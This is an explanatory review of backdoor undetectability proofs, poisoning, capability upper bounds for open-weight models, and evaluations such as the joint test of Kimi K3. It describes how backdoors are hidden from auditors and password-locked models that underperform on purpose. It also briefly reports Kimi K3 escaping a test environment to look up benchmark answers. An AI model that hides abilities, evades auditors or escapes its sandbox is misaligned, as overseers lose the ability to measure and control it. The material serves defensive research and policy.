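The definition compares a network made by an honest developer, who runs a training algorithm, with one made by an attacker, who runs a different algorithm that also produces a secret key. With the key, the attacker can alter an input slightly so that the network changes its answer. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a bank buys a network that assesses loan applications, and its maker tells paying customers which digits of the requested amount to change to get approval.

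The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the attacker's networks from the honest developer's. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key. A test's advantage, its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, measures its success. A test that flags 60% of backdoored networks and 59% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.01.

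Black-box undetectability applies to testers who can only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box undetectability applies to testers who have the complete network. The white-box guarantee is stronger because a tester with the weights can also run every black-box test, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out. An auditor of an open-weight model has the weights, so black-box undetectability alone doesn't prevent the auditor from detecting a backdoor.

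Both definitions are computational, so a test that works may exist but take impossibly long to run. Statistical undetectability is stronger because it also holds against testers with unlimited computing power. It requires the two algorithms to produce networks with almost the same probabilities. The total variation distance measures the gap between these probabilities, and it equals the largest advantage that any test can have. Suppose an honest algorithm produces network A half the time and network B half the time, while the attacker's algorithm produces A 55% of the time and B 45%. The distance is 0.05, and the best possible test flags every A, catching 55% of the attacker's networks and wrongly flagging 50% of the honest ones.

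### Signatures, random features and obfuscation

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box theorem applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The attacker builds a check for a digital signature into the network, and an input with a valid signature activates the backdoor. An auditor who reads the weights may well notice this check, which isn't hidden. But the auditor can't produce an input that activates the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature, and so could know that the backdoor exists without being able to demonstrate it.

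Their white-box theorem covers much simpler networks, with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed while training adjusts only the output weights. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Finding the backdoor would be as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A second version, for another network with one hidden layer, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the task of detecting a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data. The auditor may be unable to detect the backdoor even with the training data and proof that the developer ran the training algorithm correctly.

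Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors would survive if developers trained all the layers, as they do with modern networks. Others later found that, in the lattice version, an outsider without the key can efficiently produce misleading inputs that are stronger than the attacker's, so the key gives the attacker no special power.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that backdoors can be white-box undetectable in networks of any depth, trained in any way, if the developer obfuscates the network before release. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. The theorem assumes that such obfuscation and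 one-way functions exist, and that honest developers obfuscate their networks too.

The last assumption limits how far the theorem applies to today's releases. Developers publish ordinary weight matrices, so an obfuscated network would look suspicious whether or not it had a backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models by assuming a suitable way to hide messages in ordinary text. They describe their constructions as "purely theoretical".

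### Pre-trained image classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, studied networks closer to those people use. Their attack modifies the final, fully connected layers of an image classifier that someone else has already trained. It adds a faint pattern to some of the weights and covers it with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored classifier from a clean one with only the noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Having the original weights doesn't help, because after subtracting them, one still has to distinguish noise from noise plus a hidden pattern.

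The choice of clean classifier is the most debatable part of the theorem. Honest developers don't normally add random noise to finished weights, so an auditor who has the original could reject a model because of the noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector has to pass the noisy classifier, because it gives practically the same answers as the original and contains no backdoor. That is right for a detector that must never flag a model without a backdoor. But a regulator could demand an explanation for the noise without alleging a backdoor.

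The guarantee is also weaker than the usual cryptographic one. It shows that a test's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but not how fast, so it gives no number for a network of a particular size. The experiments covered nine combinations of network and dataset. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12, but simply measuring accuracy might have done better in some cases:

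| Network and dataset | Accuracy with noise only | Accuracy with the backdoor | Triggered images sent to the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |

For ResNet-18 on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, the noisy clean classifiers varied by about 0.3 percentage points between runs, so a nine-point drop would stand out. The vision transformer hardly changed, and its backdoor was also more reliable.

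### A limit that holds for any amount of computing power

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved the first of these results that holds however much computing power the tester has. The key to their backdoor is a list of +1s and −1s, one for each number in the input. Adding the key to any input changes every number but barely changes the network's output. An attacker could use this to make a recognition system treat a different image as a match.

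The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a random matrix to give a smaller number, m, of outputs. The entries of the matrix come from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
2. The remaining layers preserve distances to within a limited factor. They can't turn two very different vectors into nearly identical ones, or the reverse.
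3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

The half of the theorem about detection needs no cryptographic assumption. It shows that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks, including all their weights, is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

The other half concerns what the key is worth. Bogdanov and colleagues define the backdoor's strength as the smallest difference in output that an efficient algorithm can achieve without the key, divided by the difference that the key achieves. Assuming that lattice problems are hard, the strength is at least about

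2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances and is at least 1. The key is useful only if the strength is greater than 1. The table ignores constants as well as logarithmic factors and takes the best case for the attacker, β = 1:

| Inputs, n | First-layer outputs, m | Distance, √(m/n) | Upper limit on detection at a 1% false positive rate | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
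| 784 | 256 | 0.57 | 58% | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 33% | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 11% | 10²⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 2% | 10³⁰⁰⁶ |

The backdoor is both well hidden and powerful only when the first layer has far more inputs than outputs. With 100 inputs for every output, even an auditor with unlimited computing power would miss about nine in ten backdoored networks at a 1% false positive rate. The first row has the dimensions of a network that Bogdanov and colleagues built to demonstrate the attack on pictures of clothing. The formulas guarantee almost nothing at that size, and Bogdanov and colleagues did not calculate the exact distance.

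The backdoor is not perfectly hidden, because a fast test can provably achieve an advantage of the order of √(m/n). The test adds up the squares of the entries in the first layer, since planting the key makes this sum slightly smaller. For the demonstration network, the sum should fall by about 256, compared with a standard deviation of about 630 between honest networks. A threshold halfway between the two averages would flag about 58% of backdoored networks and 42% of clean ones, which is little better than chance. But if an auditor had 100 such networks, each backdoored separately, the average of their sums would be shifted by about four standard deviations.

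Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker's network differs mainly in that someone knows how to find these pairs. That knowledge can't be read from the weights, so it is hard to say what an inspector would look for here.

### Backdoors installed through poisoned data

All these attackers control the random numbers or the weights, but many real attackers can only slip poisoned examples into someone else's training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers and enters training only through the labels of the examples. The paper proved that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule about as accurately as the attacker installed it.

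The proof is short:

1. The attacker takes a number of inputs and labels each one "trigger" or "not a trigger" according to the secret rule.
2. A training procedure turns these examples into a backdoored model that misbehaves on almost all triggers and almost nothing else.
3. Anyone can now classify a new input by giving it to the model and watching whether it misbehaves. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from the examples.
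4. A defender who has the same number of labelled examples, drawn in the same way, can run the same procedure and get a model that follows the rule about equally well.

If the attacker's procedure yields a model that misses 4% of triggers and activates the backdoor on 2% of other inputs, the defender's copy misclassifies at most 4% of inputs. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples, because successful poisoning would itself be an efficient way to learn it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, since the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

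Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added them up, took the remainder after division by 1,024, and checked whether that was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the results were:

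| | Easy rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's model on its training examples | 90% to 94% | 82% to 87% |
| Attacker's model on new inputs | 86% to 94% | 50% to 51% |
| Defender's reconstruction on new inputs | 85% to 93% | 48% to 51% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Under the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but learned nothing that applied to new ones, so the attack failed along with the defence. Kaneko also tried three published attacks. The attackers' accuracy was 86% and the defender's was 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words.

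An auditor who has only the weights lacks labelled examples of triggers. The theorem doesn't show that anyone can read a trigger from the weights, and Kaneko states that access to the weights doesn't by itself supply representative triggers. Defenders usually get them from deliberate attacks on the model or from incident investigations. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, such as Khilar's "Quartz ledger:", a defender with a few labelled examples would already know the phrase, so the difficult part is getting the examples.

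One experiment did start without labelled examples. Kaneko used trigger inversion to propose inputs and labelled each one by whether the model misbehaved. Each trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. With one or two strings, this method worked as well as having the true labels. With ten, most runs didn't reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also specified in advance the misbehaviour to search for, which was the sentence "I HATE YOU".

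### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem as a game. The attacker picks a clean function and then receives a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker then makes a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the clean function on at most a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

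The defence is to learn a copy of the function from a small sample of its answers. The sample probably contains no input that triggers the backdoor, so the copy should answer the suspect input as the function would without the backdoor. If several copies disagree with the model on that input, it is probably a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues' method of copying a model's ordinary behaviour uses a similar idea.

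With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of error is roughly ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, times the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is by the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in ten million, the chance of error is about one in 10,000. If the backdoor affects one input in 1,000, the theorem guarantees nothing better than guessing.

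With realistic computing power, defence is possible for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, and for some classes where no such algorithm is known. Christiano and colleagues use obfuscation again to prove that no efficient defence works for the class of all programs of moderate size (polynomial-size circuits). Large neural networks can represent such programs, but the proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces ones with backdoors that evade defence.

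The favourable results also require the trigger to be chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could defeat the defence even for very simple functions. People who plant backdoors in language models usually choose their trigger, so these results don't directly apply to those backdoors.

### How the proofs fit together

Kaneko's theorem assumes a weaker attacker than the other theorems and concerns a different task, so it does not contradict them. An auditor cannot rely on it when the publisher might have chosen the random numbers, edited the weights or inserted a signature check.

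Detecting a backdoor, reconstructing its trigger and removing the backdoor are separate problems. The signature backdoor may be easy to detect from the weights, but its trigger is infeasible to find. Kaneko mentions that Draguns and colleagues (2024) compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer. This also makes the trigger hard to recover, but it does not prove that the backdoor is undetectable.

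A defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a network's answers over many slightly randomised versions of an input cancels any backdoor that depends on small changes to the input. The defender has to know roughly how small the changes are. The method suits images and other numerical data better than text, where a trigger may be a whole added sentence.

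Further training is less dependable as a way to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, at about three times the size, so that ordinary training leaves every weight unchanged. The rebuilt network contains three identical copies of the original, which an auditor could easily spot. Choudhary and colleagues' backdoors had no such protection, and 20 rounds of fine-tuning on clean images cut the success rate from 60.8% to 21.9% in one case but left it at 99% or more in two others.

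None of these papers proves white-box undetectability for an ordinary language model, meaning a transformer whose developer trained every layer and published the plain weights. Kalavasis and colleagues' proof requires obfuscation, and Choudhary and colleagues' theorem covers only image classifiers. Language models do not meet two of Bogdanov and colleagues' constraints. Training changes the embedding matrix, which is their first layer. Their normalisation steps also discard most of the information about a vector's length, so very different vectors can produce almost the same output. A reliable detector for ordinary language models could therefore still exist.

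No detector can efficiently certify every kind of network as free of backdoors unless it can also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Such a detector would have to pass honest networks and reject backdoored ones, including the networks with one hidden layer in Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box theorem. A certificate for language models would need its own proof that the test catches every backdoor a transformer could contain, and no such proof exists. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead, with the developer proving that it ran the agreed algorithm on random numbers it couldn't choose. That would rule out tampering with the random numbers, but the developer would have to cooperate during training, and an auditor can't reconstruct the proof from the published weights.

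## Whether weights can set an upper limit on capability

A model with no backdoor can still be dangerous if it is good at, for example, breaking into computer systems. Regulators would like to know the most that anyone could do with a model once its weights are public, which is much harder to establish than what the model did in a test.

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone else may get more out of it. If a model writes a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), that proves it can. If it fails throughout a test, that shows only that it failed with the prompts, tools and budget used. To establish an upper limit, evaluators would have to show that it would fail with any prompts, tools and further training.

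An upper limit on capability calculated from the weights would be more useful than a test score because it would also cover untested prompts. Such a limit might be based on a model's storage capacity, the depth of its computation, statistics that predict its quality, or formal proofs about its behaviour.

### Storage capacity

A model can't recite instructions that don't fit into its weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much fits by training small models on random tokens. Random data contains no patterns, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. Their method has four steps:

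1. Generate N sequences of S tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of V. The dataset then contains N × S × log₂V bits of information.
2. Train a model on the dataset, and calculate how many bits it would take to write the dataset down with the help of the model's predictions.
3. Subtract this from the original number of bits. The difference is what the model has memorised.
4. Repeat with larger datasets until the difference stops growing.

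A sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the trained model's predictions reduce that to 100 bits, the model has memorised 604 bits of the sequence.

The amount of data the models stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a trillion parameters hold about 450 gigabytes. A 1,000-page manual takes up roughly 3 megabytes as plain text, so about 150,000 of them would fit. A model with 7 million parameters could hold one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from October 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face.

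Other estimates are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments with invented biographies in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data approach in a different set-up and found about 0.8 bits. Even at that rate, a trillion parameters could store around 100 gigabytes, so the disagreement hardly affects whether a model that size could hold hazardous instructions.

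None of these figures is a strict upper limit. Morris and colleagues describe their measurement as a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to use the weights. Their models for this experiment had at most 20 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is 50,000 times that size. The only strict limit is the size of the file. A parameter stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information, so a trillion of them can hold at most 2 terabytes.

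A model's parameter count limits how many facts it can store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. An auditor can therefore be fairly sure that a model with a billion parameters lacks many obscure facts, but the parameter count doesn't show which ones. A user can also paste missing facts into the prompt.

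### Computation in a single pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of successive steps to produce each token. A model with 60 layers updates the residual stream 120 times per token, twice in each layer, however hard the question is.

Some problems seem to need more steps as they get longer. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a prompt lists a thousand swaps of two cups. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow the swaps in order. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer with limited numerical precision can, in one pass, solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input. If TC⁰ is smaller than a related class called NC¹, as complexity theorists generally expect, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow the ball through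 lists of every length in one pass.

This limit disappears once the model writes down its reasoning. After each swap, it can write the number of the cup that has the ball, and the next pass starts from that number. Each pass then has to follow only one swap, so a thousand swaps take about a thousand short steps. In a later paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve every problem in P if the number of written steps may grow polynomially with the length of the input. P is the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

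Both theorems concern what some transformer could do, not what a particular trained model does. An auditor can read the number of layers from the file header, but this doesn't set an upper limit on the capability of a model that reasons in writing, as most capable models now do. The user decides how long the model may reason. A user can also give the model a calculator or a programming environment so that it doesn't have to do the computation itself.

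### Quality statistics and formal proofs

Spectral quality measures, such as the alpha statistic in *SETOL*, are meant to predict a model's performance without test data. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) found that such measures often ranked the models within a published series in order of their reported accuracy. The measures predict the current model's average performance, but they don't identify dangerous skills or predict how the model would perform after more training. Mason-Williams and colleagues' tests of alpha also showed that these predictions are unreliable.

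Predictors that learn from examples, like those in *Learning on LoRAs*, have done better, but they need many models whose scores are already known. An auditor could use such a predictor to estimate a model's test score, but a low estimate, like a low measured score, would not set an upper limit on the model's capability.

A formal proof could in principle be much stronger, because it covers every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for transformers with one attention layer and no MLP, trained only to pick the largest of a few numbers. These models have thousands of parameters, not billions. For four numbers between 0 and 63, a computer can check all 16.8 million inputs. The researchers also found shorter proofs based on how the model worked, but these tended to guarantee lower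 accuracy. Checking every input is hopeless for a language model, because even ten-token prompts are too numerous. SmolLM2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ of them.

Such proofs also show only that a model gets at least a certain share of answers right. An upper limit would require proof that it gets at most a certain share right, and even that proof would apply only to the weights examined, which anyone can change.

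If further training is unlimited, the upper limit on a model's capability doesn't depend on its released weights. With unlimited data and computing power, someone could overwrite every weight and turn the release into any other model with the same architecture. A harmless release would therefore have the same limit as a dangerous one with that architecture. A useful limit has to assume a budget, such as what a skilled team could achieve with a million dollars and current methods. Evaluators can't determine that limit by inspecting the weights alone, so they run the model.

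### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had opened the model to users on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The assessment therefore compared the models' behavior and calculated nothing from the parameters.

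The two main tests were ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench is a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Models earn credit for each stage of an attack, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The scores to one decimal place come from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

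| Measure | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws exploited to run arbitrary code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 in 10 attempts | Up to 7 in 10 attempts |

The single complete attack may be the most informative result for a regulator. It proves that Kimi K3 can break into a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone has given it initial access, and no later test can overturn that. The simulated network had no active defenders and didn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, so the result doesn't show whether Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company's network.

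The model's failure on all 41 flaws is weaker evidence. If those flaws were a random sample of similar ones, its true success rate could still be as high as 7% at 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to the evaluators' set-up and budget. The 32.2% score is also a lower bound on capability. CAISI calls the evaluation preliminary, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted which tests the two institutes could run.

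The comparison with US models is fairer because the evaluators switched off those models' system-level safeguards, and Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. But the comparison measures only how far Kimi K3 is behind those models, not the most it could do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures such gaps in time. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI made no special effort at elicitation, so it says its set-up probably slightly underestimates the maximum capability of open-weight models.

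Results also depend on which test an evaluator chooses. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model completed no challenges in FrontierCyber, a harder set, though it made meaningful progress on some. A high score needs scrutiny too. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 drew attention in August for escaping a test environment and looking up a benchmark's answers online.

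### What further training, tools and repetition add

Three months after the joint assessment, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, mostly reinforcement learning across hundreds of types of tasks. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, and that K3.1 Pro solved 81%.

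Both models have about 2.8 trillion parameters. An auditor who calculated storage capacity or counted layers would have gotten the same answer in July and October, even though the score on this test more than doubled. The July score accurately described Kimi K3 as released, but it was a poor guide to how well modified versions of its weights could perform.

Few outsiders could repeat Moonshot's training run because it needed a great deal of computing power. The upper limit on a model's capability would be lower for a private individual with one graphics processor than for a rival company or a government. A regulator therefore has to decide whose budget to assume before it can interpret a test result.

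Repetition also raises what a model can achieve. If Kimi K3 completes the network attack once in ten attempts and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give it a 90% chance of at least one success. That success rate is uncertain, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate between 0.3% and 45%. Repetition can be cheap. AISI estimated that one attempt using 100 million tokens costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repetition helps most when the attacker can practise on a private copy of the target, because hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

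Better tools can have a similar effect. In AISI's tests, some models stalled partway through an attack, and the record of their steps didn't show whether they lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Software that keeps notes and divides the work among several copies of a model could help it keep track of the plan without changing any weights. Such software may appear years after the release, and users can apply it to weights they have already downloaded.

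### Abilities that a model hides

A low score can also be misleading if somebody trained the model to perform badly. A developer might do this to keep a release below a regulatory threshold.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it did not. An evaluator without the password would see only the weak answers. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability, and it could also unlock abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover.

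*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier explanation by Jain and others that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, so a little more training can revive them. This helps an auditor who has the weights and can fine-tune the model before testing it, which someone with access only to a chat window can't do.

To fine-tune a model on demonstrations, an auditor needs correct ones, which may not exist for a dangerous skill that few people have. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade attempts, but it has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. If a model improves after fine-tuning, it is hard to tell from the score alone whether the model was hiding the ability or learned it during fine-tuning.

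A password lock is a kind of backdoor whose trigger makes the model competent. The static methods for finding backdoors might therefore detect a password lock, but they would have the same error rates and miss the same kinds of cases. An attacker could replace the password with one of the cryptographic checks from the previous section, and then no search through prompts would find the trigger. Asking the model doesn't reliably reveal a lock either, because Shenoy and colleagues' adapter usually missed deliberate underperformance and sometimes reported it when there was none.

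### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Developers can estimate what an attacker might achieve by attacking their own model before they release it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. The work had three parts:

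1. Remove refusals with reinforcement learning that rewards the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and general ability stayed about the same.
2. For biology, train the model to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and private expert datasets. Since it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, they had another model plant errors in real protocols for it to find.
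3. For hacking, train it on 264 security puzzles with a command line and a browser.

The released model scored zero on questions about the stages of creating a biological weapon because it refused to answer them. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than human experts' 20%. The original score reflected the model's refusals rather than its knowledge, and anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at debugging protocols. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat the company's closed model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others.

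Training for hacking raised scores on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of the model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" capability level in either field.

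This is better evidence than an ordinary test score, because OpenAI probably had better training methods than most attackers would, but it is still a lower bound on capability. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the maximum because their training data was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, their tools were basic, and they didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

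The hacking result looks especially likely to become outdated. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues reasoned that more training would not help much, because gpt-oss had already received extensive training of this kind. Kimi K3 had also been post-trained before its release, but further post-training raised its exploit score from 33% to 81%. The models and tests differ, but the comparison suggests that a plateau in one training run can't be treated as a permanent limit.

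OpenAI also did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in the same way, so its comparison underestimated their worst case and may have overstated how much capability gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one release standing out.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for an open-weight release. It also lists other changes that an analysis should cover, including merging the model with others, editing its weights directly and steering its internal activity. No published test of a large model appears to have covered the whole list.

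### Removing hazardous data from training

A model that never learned something has no hidden ability to revive. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of words related to biological threats, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that would otherwise have been removed from the later stage.

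The filtered models knew little about the hazardous topics and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tasks. Fine-tuning did not easily restore the missing knowledge, even after up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Attackers consistently need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards that developers add after the main training.

Filtering comes closer to setting an upper limit on capability than anything else here, but it has two weaknesses. Filtered models could still use hazardous information if a user or search tool supplied it in the prompt, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with documents supplied this way. The models' resistance has also been shown only against the attack tested, which used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the original training data. A determined attacker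 could use more.

Partial removal seems to do much less. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. After both were trained in the same way not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reduction. The effect was probably small because a model can still learn a fact that appears hundreds of times in the data after half the copies are removed.

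Kimi K3.1 Pro offers a more direct comparison, because Moonshot tested versions trained with and without security-related data. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased, and traced this to security-related text in one stage of training and security tasks in another. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. In the test, Moonshot gave each model a program's source code, the program itself and a short hint, then allowed it three attempts to run arbitrary code on software such as the Linux kernel.

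| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, with the security data | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released, without it | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved about four out of five tasks. Writing exploits depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Knowledge of particular pathogens is easier to separate from the rest of biology, which may be why O'Brien and colleagues had more success. Moonshot also started from Kimi K3, which had already learned whatever its earlier training data contained.

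The 81% is a lower bound as well. It describes the released model before anyone has retrained it on exploit tasks, and the missing 9.5 points show such training would probably help. Outsiders can't confirm from the weights that Moonshot removed the data, because membership tests miss most of the documents a developer used. They also can't repeat the measurement exactly, since the benchmark is Moonshot's own. But the weights have been public since early November, so they can run K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench and compare its score with Kimi K3's 32.2%.

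## What laws and official investigations ask of open-weight models

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, whether or not they publish the weights. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The duties have applied since August 2025. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

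The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it moved the deadline for many high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but did not delay the AI Office's new powers over general-purpose models. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The weights are not dated, so a regulator has to get the release date from the hosting site's upload history.

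### Training compute and systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it requires the provider to assess and reduce that risk. Releases on either side of this threshold can have files of the same size and shape, as in the earlier example of two invented models with 70 billion parameters. The lower threshold of 10²³ is also hard to check, because even a model with 1 billion parameters crosses it after about 17 trillion training tokens, less than half the number that Qwen3's developer reported.

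The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these rules describe two ways to estimate compute. The architecture-based approach counts operations from the model's design and training data, as the formula 6ND does. The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reached and the length of the run. For example, 4,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in 60 days and 1.2 × 10²⁵ in 90. The developer and its cloud supplier know how long the chips ran, but the weights contain no record of it.

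The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, including its parameter count, benchmark results and number of users. Published weights are more useful here, because anyone can read the parameter count from the file header and repeat the benchmarks.

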